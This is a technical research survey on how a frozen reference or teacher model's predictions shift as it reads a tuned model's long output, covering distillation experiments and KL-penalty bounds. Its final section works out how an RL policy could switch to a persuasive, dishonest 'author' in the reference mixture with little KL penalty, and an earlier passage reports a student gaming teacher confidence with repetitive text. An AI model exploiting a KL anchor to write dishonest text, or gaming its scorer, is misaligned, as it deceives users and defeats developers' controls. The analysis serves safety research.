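In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much larger KL divergence from the original model after supervised fine-tuning than after RL. In two example queries, about 15 tokens changed rank for the RL model, compared with 390 and 158 for the fine-tuned one. Meng and colleagues saw the same contrast when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples of another model's reasoning.

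Small differences at each token can still add up over a long trajectory. Meng and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ at every position left unswapped, the divergence over whole answers is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of those positions. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 3,000 such positions, this bound is 30 nats. The actual divergence may be far lower, since most positions fall well below any such threshold.

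### Divergence by position in longer answers

In the reasoning models, average divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle and rose modestly again at the end. Meng and colleagues attribute the late rise to changes in how the RL model formats and ends its answers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Individual answers were much less regular, with high-divergence tokens scattered throughout.

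So divergence depends on position, but these measurements are weak evidence about the lengths that matter most for a reference model. The researchers divided each token's position by the length of its answer before averaging, so the curve cannot show how many tokens the base model has to read before the divergence drops. The 5% mark is token 50 in an answer of 1,000 tokens and token 500 in one of 10,000. The answers were also fairly short by current standards. In the swapping experiments they could not exceed 8,000 tokens, and the counts and percentages in the table imply typical lengths of very roughly 600 to 3,600. Ivison and colleagues' terminal agents could produce up to 65,536 tokens.

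### Two readings of the decline

The fall in divergence has two possible explanations, with different consequences for a reference model. The base model may have inferred from the text that the author resembles the tuned model and changed its predictions to match, as the mixture-of-authors model would predict. Its answer to the next question could then differ from its answer in a short-prompt audit. Alternatively, later tokens may be easier to predict. Once an answer contains a method and half an equation, almost any competent model can predict the rest, so the two models agree more often even though the base model's inference about the author has not changed.

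The average divergence over positions can fall because the base model has moved toward the tuned one or because fewer positions offer a real choice, and the average alone cannot show which. Suppose one position in five near the start of an answer is a real choice, and the models differ by 1.5 nats at each of these and agree everywhere else. The average divergence is then 0.30 nats. If it later falls to 0.06, one position in five may still be a choice, with the base model having moved close enough to the tuned one that they differ by only 0.3 nats at each. Or the models may still differ by 1.5 nats at each choice, but only one position in 25 is now a choice.

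There is good evidence that tokens become easier to predict as a text grows. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a model's *branching factor*, the number of next tokens it effectively chooses between. This is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that always picks evenly among four options has a branching factor of 4. The researchers had Llama-3-70B and its tuned version each write their own answers. The base model's branching factor was usually two to five times higher, but both usually declined as the answer grew. By substituting different prefixes, the researchers traced most of the decline to the model conditioning on its own earlier output, an effect separate from tuning. Unexpected text in the context temporarily reversed the decline.

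Part of that decline may come from their sampling, which drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment with a similar base model, entropy fell only when sampling favoured probable tokens.

Another clue is that disagreement also comes early in text that no tuned model wrote. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, write solutions to mathematics problems, and compared its predictions with those of the tuned Qwen3-8B. They marked the 1% of tokens in each solution where the two models disagreed most. These tokens were most common about 5% of the way through and close to their average frequency by 20%, and they were disproportionately words that plan the next step. The base model wrote all of this text, so it cannot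 have picked up the tuned model's manner from it.

This supports the second reading, with two reservations. Shen and colleagues measured disagreement by cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence of the base model from the tuned one plus the base model's own entropy:

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}})+H(p_{\text{base}})$$

If the base model's predictions are less certain near the start, the measure will be higher there even if the KL divergence is constant. The tuned model also conditions on the prefix, so it may be adapting to the base model's way of writing, which would reduce the disagreement too.

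*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* shows nearly identical histograms of KL divergence for answers written by the base model and answers written by the RL model. The base model could still be moving closer to the RL model as it reads the RL model's text. If, by the same symmetry, the RL model also moves closer to the base model when reading the base model's text, the divergence would shrink in both cases. The histograms also combine all positions, which could hide a difference that appears only late in an answer.

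The same work gives a reason why the base and tuned models should agree on predictable tokens. For an unclipped token, the size of the RL gradient with respect to the model's output scores is proportional to $1-\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Training therefore changes little where the model is already nearly certain, so the two models have few places to differ in text full of such tokens. Meng and colleagues found exceptions, in which DAPO had overturned confident predictions.

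Two of their results also suggest that the base model does not fully adopt the tuned model's habits. When they put a limited number of RL tokens into the base model's answer and let it finish alone, accuracy rose gradually with the number of tokens, so the first few were probably not enough to make it reason like the RL model. On text from the supervised fine-tuned model, the divergence stayed elevated for the entire answer, even after several hundred tokens or more.

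Evidence for the first reading comes mainly from experiments in which the base model then does something new. URIAL changes the base model's answers to queries unrelated to its three examples, which easier tokens cannot explain. Yang and colleagues found that a short prefix in an assistant's style makes a base model's continuation much more predictable, though the continuations it narrows to may not be the ones the tuned model would write. Both processes probably contribute, with easier tokens explaining much of the decline within a single answer, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

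### A control with three writers

An experiment that separates the readings has to hold the predicted text fixed while changing who wrote the text before it. A researcher could collect long answers to the same problems from the base model itself, from people and from the tuned model, and cut them all to $n$ tokens. After each one comes the same new question, $q$, on a different subject and with a yes-or-no answer. If $c_w^n$ is the prefix from writer $w$, the quantity to track is

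$$D_w(n)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid c_w^n,q)\big)$$

The tuned model is given only the question, so its distribution is a target that does not change with the prefix. The three curves have the same value at $n=0$.

| Explanation | After the tuned model's text | After human text | After the base model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model infers the tuned model's kind of author | Falls as $n$ grows | Falls less, or not at all | Falls less, or not at all |
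| Later tokens within an answer are easier | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Any long text changes the predictions | Changes | Changes about as much | Changes about as much |

Suppose the divergence starts at 0.8 nats and, after 4,000 tokens, is 0.3 following the tuned model's text and 0.7 following either of the others. Of the 0.5 nat drop, 0.1 would have happened with any text of that length, and 0.4 depends on who wrote it. The researcher should also record the ordinary divergence $D_t$ along all three texts. If $D_t$ falls equally on all three while $D_w(n)$ stays flat, the second reading is enough to explain the decline.

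The three prefixes must match in more than length. Lin and colleagues observed that base models often repeat the question or invent new ones instead of answering, so they need an introductory prompt, and the same prompt would have to precede the other two texts. Human answers should be newer than the base model's training data, or the model may have memorized them. The tuned model's solutions will also be correct more often, which may shift the base model's predictions toward competent authors in general rather than toward the tuned model. The comparison should therefore include sets of answers matched for correctness.

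The published experiments each cover part of this design. Shen and colleagues used text from the base model, Meng and colleagues used text from tuned models, and *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* used both. None of them included human text or followed the text with an unrelated question, and all of them compared the tuned model with a base model. The reference model is more commonly a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, whose predictions probably start closer to the output of the model trained from it with RL than a base model's would.

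### A shift toward honesty

A reference model would not necessarily become less honest if it started predicting text as the tuned model's author would write it. On the tests by Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7b scored 3.14 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 1.57 for safety with a bare template, and 4.16 and 4.29 with the URIAL prompt. Worked examples with plain answers and no description of an assistant raised the scores only to 3.56 and 1.97, so format alone does not explain the gains. Extending URIAL to eight examples, about 2,000 tokens, raised safety to 4.97 and lowered factual accuracy slightly, to 4.09.

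Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the base model answering the question at all, and GPT-4, which graded the answers, may have favoured a confident and orderly style. The safety score rose partly because one of the three examples showed how to handle a harmful request. Some improvement is still plausible on the mixture view, since a page of careful answers makes careless authors less likely.

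A short-prompt audit of a base model would therefore understate the model's honesty on trajectories from a careful policy and overstate it on trajectories from a persuasive one. RL can turn a careful policy into a persuasive one during a single training run, but the audit result would not change because the reference model is frozen.

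## What happens to a fixed teacher on a student's long output

In on-policy distillation, a fixed teacher scores long text that a student wrote, as a reference model would. Developers often use this method to pass a large model's reasoning to a smaller one. Several papers from 2026 measure how the teacher's predictions change as the student's text grows.

### A KL penalty with no task reward

Take the KL-regularized objective from the first section, set the task reward to zero and use the teacher $\pi_T$ as the reference. What remains is

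$$\max_\pi\;-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big]$$

The coefficient $\beta$ now only changes the scale, so this is the same as minimizing the KL divergence of the student from the teacher on the student's own text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss, which is the usual one for on-policy distillation.

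Most implementations simplify the gradient. *ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives the full version, in which each token's update is weighted by its own log ratio and those of all later tokens, then sets the discount factor for later tokens to zero. Each update is then weighted only by that token's own log ratio, as when GRPO puts the penalty in the loss. Liu and colleagues restored the later terms with four different discount factors. None improved on the standard loss, and two made the student's output collapse into low entropy. Liu and colleagues suspect that noise from hundreds of later tokens swamps the signal about any one choice.

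Distillation differs from KL anchoring in the direction of training. A distilled student starts some distance from the teacher and moves toward it, whereas an RL policy starts at or near its reference and the reward pulls it away. The teacher is also usually stronger than the student, while a reference is normally no stronger than the policy. The experiments in these papers are mostly on mathematics and code, and none is designed to measure honesty. They mainly test whether the teacher can still reach the right answer. The results therefore show how well a fixed model stays competent on someone else's text, but they bear on its honesty only by analogy, because a wrong answer to a competition problem is not a lie.

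### A teacher that becomes less certain

Liu and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, begin solutions to AIME problems. They cut the solutions off at various lengths and had a 32-billion-parameter teacher from the same series finish them. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher reached the correct answer less often and gave a lower probability to its most likely next token. That probability stayed significantly higher on prefixes the teacher had written itself, so length alone does not explain the drop.

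They fitted a sigmoid to the teacher's accuracy after $t$ thousand tokens of student text:

$$C(t)=b+\frac{A}{1+e^{\varepsilon(t-t^*)}}$$

Here $b$ is the level at which accuracy settles, $A$ is the size of the drop, $t^*$ is its midpoint and $\varepsilon$ its steepness. They fitted the formula once with the original student's text and once with text from the student after distillation. The last three rows of the table come from putting the fitted values back into it.

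| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint $t^*$ | 7,430 tokens | 7,040 tokens |
| Steepness $\varepsilon$ | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Final level $b$ | 41% | 23% |
| Accuracy with no student text | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy after 7,000 tokens | 59% | 50% |
| Accuracy after 14,000 tokens | 48% | 31% |

Liu and colleagues read the earlier midpoint as a sign of a vicious cycle, in which training moves the student into text where the teacher is less useful, and the student then drifts further. But the midpoint moved by only 390 tokens. The lower final level is the larger change, and it is strange for a method meant to bring the student closer to the teacher. The fits cannot show a cycle from only two snapshots, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Selection may also contribute. If the long prefixes come only from solutions that were still unfinished, they come disproportionately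 from hard problems, and the remaining problems would be harder still if the student had learned to finish the easier ones sooner.

In practice, very long training outputs should therefore stop helping. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy after distillation with different limits on output length. The teacher in these runs was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, not the 32-billion-parameter one.

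| Longest output in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 42.9% | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| 9,000 tokens | 45.8% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.2% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| 39,000 tokens | 43.3% | 32.1% | 30.0% |

The improvement from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens is clear only in the 2024 problems. The decline from 9,000 to 39,000 appears in all three years but is small. Each figure is based on 240 answers, eight to each of 30 problems, so the decline amounts to six, four and five answers in the three years.

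Liang and colleagues found the same rise in uncertainty with other models. Across 2,048 student outputs, the teacher's branching factor, its effective number of options for the next token, grew with position. They also found that the share of outputs in which every token so far was in the teacher's top $k$ collapsed quickly. This share is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because it can only fall with position. If every token had a constant 1% chance of falling outside the top $k$, half of the outputs would have had at least one such token by position 69 without any drift.

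*Teacher Should Think Ahead* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) has the cleanest control for authorship. It compares two continuations from the same point in a student's answer, one written by the teacher and one by the student, and measures the teacher's entropy along both. Entropy fell steadily along the teacher's continuation and showed no comparable fall along the student's. The starting text and the number of added tokens were the same, so the difference comes from who wrote the continuation. This is close to the three-writer control proposed in the previous section, except that the text being predicted also differs between the two branches.

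### Whether a diffuse teacher still corrects

Liu and colleagues argue that this uncertainty destroys the training signal. In the extreme case, the teacher gives every token in a vocabulary $V$ the same probability, so $\log\pi_T=-\log|V|$ whatever the student generates. The log ratio then depends only on the student's probabilities. They conclude that the student reinforces its own tendencies, drifts further from text the teacher predicts well, and makes the teacher even more uncertain.

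The first step is right: a perfectly uniform teacher can't tell a good token from a bad one. But the remaining signal does not reinforce the student's habits. The divergence from a uniform teacher is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\log|V|-H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the student's entropy. Minimizing it raises that entropy, which flattens the student's distribution. If the student gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives each 0.5, the per-token rewards are $\log(0.5/0.9)\approx-0.59$ and $\log(0.5/0.1)\approx1.61$. Training therefore makes the student's favourite word less likely. The paper's own proof notes that the update lowers the probability of such tokens, and then describes this as reinforcement.

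The argument also needs the signal to shrink steadily as the teacher's entropy rises toward its maximum. Liu and colleagues measure the signal by how much $\log\pi_T$ varies over the tokens that the student might choose, and claim that

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_T(y)\big]\le\log^2|V|-H(\pi_T)^2$$

The proof assumes that no token has a probability below $1/|V|$, which holds only for a uniform distribution. If there are four possible next tokens, the teacher might give three of them about a third each and the last one 0.0001, while the student gives one of the first three and the last a probability of 0.5 each. The variance is then about 16.4, but the supposed limit is 0.71. A teacher can spread its probability widely over several good continuations and still give a bad one almost none.

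High entropy therefore doesn't show that a reference has stopped protecting anything. Its effect on honesty depends on how it divides probability between true and false continuations, and a reference that is unsure how to phrase a true statement may still put most of its probability on true ones. The teacher's distribution in the AIME experiment was also far from uniform, since by the fitted curve it still solved 31% of the problems after 14,000 tokens of the distilled student's text.

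The claim that drift causes more drift has less support. The proof sketch assumes that every departure from the teacher's preferred token moves the text further from what the teacher would write, which excludes a student that corrects its mistakes. The measured decline in accuracy doesn't depend on this theory.

### Long text or wrong text

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated correct from incorrect student answers, cut them into prefixes of different lengths, and had the teacher complete them. The teacher is the same Qwen3 model as the student, but its prompt also contains a reference solution. On four sets of mathematics problems, the teacher's accuracy fell as prefixes from incorrect answers grew longer, but stayed stable or improved as prefixes from correct answers did.

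The teacher's uncertainty also differed between correct and incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues averaged the teacher's entropy over all the tokens up to each position, because the entropy at a single token fluctuates too much to be useful. The curves for correct and incorrect answers nearly coincided at first, but after they crossed for the last time, the curve for incorrect answers stayed higher.

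Length by itself, then, did not make this teacher unreliable. Part of the split in accuracy comes from the test itself, because a nearly complete correct answer is easy to finish correctly, and a nearly complete incorrect one leaves little to do except repeat the mistake. The teacher often continued the wrong argument even with a reference solution in its context, which is more telling. Similarly, the agents in the takeover experiments often named the correct goal but failed to return to it.

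In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a way to tell how much of such a decline is unavoidable. They cut student answers at different fractions of their length and had two teachers complete them. They then trained each teacher further with RL on prefixes of this kind, rewarding correct final answers, and retested it on the same prefixes as before. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

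| Share of the student's answer in the context | Qwen3-4B, original | Qwen3-4B, adapted | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% | 46.6% | 49.1% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 43.4% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 48.6% | 37.7% | 44.3% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The student is a natural baseline because its average accuracy when continuing its own samples is the same wherever they are cut. Each completed answer is still a sample from the student. For the student paired with Qwen3-4B, this accuracy was 12.5%. The original teacher's accuracy was 48.5 points higher with no student text in the context, but only 9.9 points higher after 90% of the student's answer. The other teacher's lead fell from 17.1 to 6.9 points.

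Some of this convergence was unavoidable, because a teacher given the student's entire answer can only get the student's score. But from the same prefixes, the adapted Qwen3-4B reached 47.7% and the original only 22.4%, even though the adapted model had become worse at solving problems from scratch. Much of the lost accuracy was therefore recoverable, and the original teacher's main problem was probably a tendency to follow the text it was given, rather than a lack of ability or of room to correct it.

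Nearly three-quarters of Qwen3-4B's total loss occurred within the first quarter of the student's answer. The student in that pair was a base model. The loss was much smaller in the other pair, where both models had learned from similar reasoning traces. A base model's solutions probably look quite different from the teacher's own, so the teacher may have picked up a less careful way of working along with the errors, which would fit the view of a model as a mixture of authors. Zhang and colleagues note that they did not test prefixes of the same length from the teacher or from an unrelated model, so they cannot separate the effect of the prefix's author from the effects of its length or difficulty.

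### A teacher that agrees

The loss is small when the teacher is uncertain and spreads its probability over many continuations. It is also small when the teacher becomes confident in the same continuation as the student, but that is a different problem.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Shared Prefixes Hide*, measured how much each token contributes to a distillation update. For a sampled token with probability $p$ under the teacher and $q$ under the student, they multiplied the size of the disagreement, $|\log p-\log q|$, by how strongly the token's log-probability responds to changes in the student's output scores. At each of three points in training, 73% to 75% of the tokens together supplied less than 0.5% of the total.

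The headline figure combines two groups of weak tokens. In the first, the student and teacher nearly agree, and their log-probabilities differ by at most 0.05. In the second, the student gives its token a probability of at least 0.95 and the teacher gives it clearly less. The update is weak in the second group because the signal at the token's own score shrinks in proportion to $1-q$. If the student's probability is $q=0.99$ and the teacher's is $p=0.5$, they disagree by 0.68 nats but the signal is only 0.007. If $q=0.6$ and $p=0.3$, they disagree by almost the same amount, 0.69 nats, but the signal is 40 times larger. A KL penalty has the same weakness. Once a policy is nearly certain of a false word, it can incur a noticeable penalty each time it uses the word and still receive only a weak push to change it.

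To find out which weak tokens depended on earlier reasoning, Lin and colleagues hid parts of the student's answer from the student during its update, while the teacher still saw everything. The same tokens' share of the signal rose from about 0.5% to 16–23%, and nearly half of the tokens in the agreement group gained signal.

This does not show that the prefix had caused the teacher to agree. If $r$ is the student's probability for the token with part of the text hidden, the disagreement changes from $\log p-\log q$ to

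$$\log p-\log r=(\log p-\log q)+(\log q-\log r)$$

The teacher's term, $\log p$, is the same on both sides, so the whole change comes from the student. Testing the teacher would require the reverse experiment, which removes the earlier text from the teacher's context and leaves the student's context unchanged. Even then, a change in the teacher's predictions would often be harmless, because a teacher needs the earlier steps of a calculation to predict the next one.

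*Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, the teacher briefly took over from a student in the middle of an answer. The trigger was a position where the teacher's most likely next token was a word of reconsideration, such as "Wait" or "But", and no such word was among the student's likely choices. Replacing only that word each time, or 0.35% of all tokens, raised accuracy on 128 problems from 27.7% to 35.0%. Longer takeovers of a fixed length gave 42.0% accuracy when they began at the first triggers, but 34.0% and then 29.5% when the teacher had to skip triggers first. The gap between the two models' log-probabilities also narrowed as the text grew.

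Xu and colleagues conclude that the student's context shifts the teacher's predictions until the teacher can no longer redirect the answer. This would be a problem for a KL penalty, because the penalty would shrink while the text was still wrong. But there are other possible explanations. They delayed takeovers by skipping triggers before each one, so the later interventions were probably also fewer. Early errors may also be easier to repair, and the gap between teacher and student may narrow because later tokens are easier to predict, as with base and tuned models in the previous section. One further result does support their conclusion. With the longest takeovers, when the teacher wrote 28.5% of the tokens, accuracy reached only 43.6%, compared with 60.6% when the teacher worked alone.

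An uncertain reference affects the penalty differently from one that agrees with the policy. Suppose a policy makes a false statement with probability 95% at some point in a trajectory. The last column of the table uses the reward from the first section, where the judge scores the false answer 0.3 higher and $\beta=0.1$.

| Reference on this prefix | Its probability for the false statement | KL penalty | Its log odds against the false statement | False answers under the optimal policy |
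|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged from the short-prompt audit | 1% | 4.18 nats | 4.60 | 17% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 0.49 nats | 0 | 95% |
| Agreeing | 95% | 0 nats | −2.94 | 99.7% |

The uncertain reference gives truth and falsehood about the same probability, so the reward determines which one the policy learns to produce. The agreeing reference gives the falsehood a higher probability, so a policy that returned to telling the truth would incur a larger KL penalty. A developer who monitored only the reference's confidence would notice the uncertainty but miss the agreement, because a peak probability of 95% looks almost as normal as one of 99%.

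Liu and colleagues compared model pairs and found that the student's and teacher's log-probabilities stayed tightly correlated throughout training when the teacher was an RL-trained version of the student's own starting model. The correlation was much looser when the two came from different base models. A policy and its reference normally share a starting model, so a KL anchor is more likely to fail because the reference assigns high probability to whatever the policy writes than because the reference becomes increasingly uncertain, which is the failure most of these papers study. None of the papers tests a policy that has been rewarded for false claims.

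### What the remedies would do to an anchor

The simplest remedy is to stop training on late tokens. Liang and colleagues train on only the first 64 to 2,048 tokens of an output that may have 8,192. To choose the length of this window, they finish a small number of outputs in the background and compare the gradient from each candidate window with the gradient from the whole text. They use the shortest window for which the cosine between the two is at least 0.707. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a much larger teacher, this method averaged 40.3% accuracy on mathematics and code, against 37.2% with full outputs, and used about a quarter of the computation. With a 4-billion-parameter student trained on one task at a time, average accuracy was 60.9% against 59.3%, though one coding benchmark fell from 92.6% to 85.9%.

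Wang and colleagues cut only the incorrect answers, at the point where the two entropy curves last cross. On these answers they use the usual $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_T)$, which lets the teacher push down a token's probability without limit. On correct answers they switch to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi)$, which limits how hard the teacher can push down the tokens. They report consistent improvements over plain self-distillation with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

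Truncation works for teaching because a student that learns to reason well in its first thousand tokens will often continue well. It is a poor fit for KL anchoring, because a penalty that stopped at token 2,000 would not constrain anything the policy wrote afterwards, while the task reward would still apply to the whole trajectory.

Other methods let the teacher write some of the text. In Xu and colleagues' full method, the teacher takes over at most twice per answer, for about three short paragraphs each time, and the answer ends after the second takeover. This improved the 1.7-billion-parameter student by an average of 5.73 points over standard distillation on eight mathematics benchmarks, with training outputs less than half as long. Zhou and colleagues leave the student's answer intact and attach teacher continuations at the positions of greatest disagreement. They derive a limit on how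 long a continuation should be. Averaging over $m$ tokens reduces the noise in the gradient roughly as $A/m$, but each added teacher token moves the context further from what the student would have written, at a cost that grows as $B\kappa m$, where $\kappa$ bounds the divergence per step. The sum is smallest at

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{A}{B\kappa}}$$

so a teacher that diverges four times as fast from the student should write half as much. They report consistent gains in mathematics and code.

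Mixing honest text from the reference into the policy's output would give the anchor more evidence of an honest author and could slow the drift, but only during training. In deployment, the policy continues its own text with no reference text mixed in, and the penalty was supposed to restrain its behaviour there.

Liu and colleagues instead reward the student for choosing tokens after which the teacher is more confident. At each position where the student is unsure, the method takes the student's eight most likely tokens and compares the teacher's highest next-token probability after each one. Average accuracy rose by 2.57 points for a 7-billion-parameter student. For the smaller student, the method did worse than standard distillation on all three AIME sets with a limit of 3,000 tokens, but better by 2.9 to 4.9 points with a limit of 39,000.

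Making this reward ten times stronger sharply reduced accuracy. The student learned to write repetitive text, which made the teacher confident without solving the problem. This is a measured case of a student raising its score by changing the fixed teacher's context instead of improving its own answer. It also shows why confidence is a poor target for an anchor, since a reference model can be just as confident when it agrees with a falsehood.

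As a remedy, Lin and colleagues hide a random 20% of the student's earlier reasoning during updates. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.3% to 32.8%, and two further training runs gave nearly the same result. The student did not improve when it served as its own teacher, so the gain depends on having a better model to learn from. The method does not change the teacher's context, so it would not help a reference that has drifted.

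### Whether an adapted teacher is still the audited model

Training the teacher on student prefixes is the only remedy here that addresses the fixed model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues collect the student's answers, cut each at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length, and train the teacher to reach correct answers from there. They then freeze the teacher and distil as usual. With three different teachers, the students gained 3.78, 3.03 and 0.82 points over standard distillation. As a control, two of the teachers received the same amount of RL from clean prompts, and the gains were only 0.45 and 2.16 points. Most of the benefit in the first teacher-student pair therefore came from practice on the student's text. Zhang and colleagues report single runs without confidence intervals, and they warn against treating the smallest gain as established.

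A developer could likewise train a reference model to return to honest statements after a dishonest prefix, but it would then no longer be the model the developer audited. Its behavior would change in short contexts too. Qwen3-4B lost 6.6 points on problems with no student text, which is the condition a short-prompt audit tests. The developer would have to repeat the original audit and add one on the policy's prefixes. One round of adaptation may also not last, because the policy keeps changing. When Zhang and colleagues ran a second round with fresh prefixes, the student improved by another 1.27 points, though both models had also had more training by then.

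Choosing the reward is a harder problem. A program can check the final answer to a competition problem, so Zhang and colleagues could train their teachers with a nearly faultless reward. Nobody has an equally reliable check for honesty in open-ended text, and a developer who had one could use it to train the policy directly. If the check is fallible, the adapted reference might learn to produce recoveries that merely sound honest. A base model was attractive as an anchor because it had never been rewarded for being convincing, and this training would remove that advantage.

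## How a policy can exploit the shift under a KL penalty

A policy can write dishonest text with little KL penalty even if nobody has retrained the reference model. If the reference gives a small probability to a persuasive, careless author, the policy can write as that author would, and the total KL divergence has an upper limit however long the text becomes.

### The price of a change of author

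Suppose the reference is an exact mixture of authors, and let $w_j$ be the weight of author $j$ once the reference has read the prompt. The probability of a response is a sum with one nonnegative term per author, so it is at least as large as any single term:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(y\mid x)\;\ge\;w_j\,p_j(y\mid x)$$

If the policy writes exactly as author $j$ would, its log ratio to the reference is therefore limited for every possible response:

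$$\log\frac{p_j(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w_j}$$

The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio, so it has the same limit, regardless of the response's length. For the persuader in the earlier two-author example, whose weight is 0.0001, the limit is 9.2 nats. Over a 10,000-token response, that averages about 0.0009 nats per token.

With $\beta=0.05$, the KL penalty for switching is at most 0.46 in reward. A policy that keeps matching the reference incurs no penalty, so switching is better if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.46. That is a large gain if the judge gives the whole trajectory one score between 0 and 1, but it is easier to reach if rewards accumulate. For example, if each false claim that the judge accepts adds 0.02, 24 of them add 0.48, which exceeds the penalty, and each later one adds to the net gain.

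A policy will rarely match one of the reference's authors exactly. The same inequality gives a more general limit:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{w_j}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_j)$$

The second term can grow with length. A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token adds 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, and a mismatch of 0.01 adds 100. The KL penalty stays nearly fixed only if the reference model contains an author very close to the one the reward favours.

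For agents, tool output can also change the reference's weights on authors, but the penalty covers only the tokens that the policy wrote. Output that would be unusual in author $j$'s documents lowers that author's weight, and the policy incurs a further penalty while its own text raises the weight again. The original limit still holds if the tool output is equally likely under every author.

The policy could also write honestly at first and switch later. If each author in the mixture always writes the same way, the switch adds more KL the longer the policy waits. If each careful token lowers the persuader's log odds by 0.05 nats, switching after 1,000 careful tokens adds about 59 nats. But real documents can change character, as when a factual article ends in a sales pitch. If the careful author instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance at every token of permanently becoming persuasive, switching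 after 1,000 careful tokens adds only about 9.3 nats.

RL also has to find the switch to another author. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference writes as author $j$ with probability $w_j$, so a run of 100,000 trajectories would include about ten by an author with a weight of 0.0001. Switching to an author with a weight of $e^{-50}$ would add only 50 nats of KL divergence, but sampling would almost never produce that author, and training could reach it only through intermediate styles that also score well. *RL's Razor*, a workshop paper on forgetting, reports that RL on a model's own outputs tends toward the solutions to a task with the smallest KL divergence. This tendency would favour a change of author that adds less KL divergence over one that adds more, but it would equally favour an honest solution that scored as well and lay closer to the starting model.

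### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Recall that the optimal policy is the reference reweighted by reward. With $Z$ for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1,

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve this for $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute the result into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star)$$

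The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi_\star$.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference as a prior over texts and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence. The optimal policy is then the posterior, and RL with the penalty is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimizing a KL divergence. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, an outcome they call distribution collapse.

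When the reference is a mixture of authors, the reward also acts as evidence about who is writing. Substituting the mixture into the formula for $\pi_\star$ gives author $j$ a new weight:

$$w_j^\star=\frac{w_jZ_j}{\sum_a w_aZ_a},\qquad Z_j=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_j}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The table applies this to the two authors from before, with $\beta=0.05$ and the simplifying assumption that all of an author's texts earn the same reward.

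| Persuader's advantage in reward | Factor on the persuader's odds | Share of trajectories by the persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 403 | 3.9% |
| 0.46 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 163,000 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 485 million | 99.998% |

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. The developer may define the wrong target distribution, or the algorithm may approximate the right one badly. A switch to the persuader is the first kind of failure. The table gives the shares for a perfectly trained policy, so a better optimizer would only bring the actual policy closer to them.

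The Bayesian view has gaps, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. It does not explain an earlier finding that reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A single switch between two authors would not produce this square-root relationship either. As the persuader's share in the example grows from 10% to 50% to 100%, the divergence rises from 0.6 to 3.9 to 9.2 nats, so reward rises more nearly in proportion to the divergence than to its square root. Ordinary RLHF runs therefore probably involve many small adjustments, whether or not they also involve a change of author.

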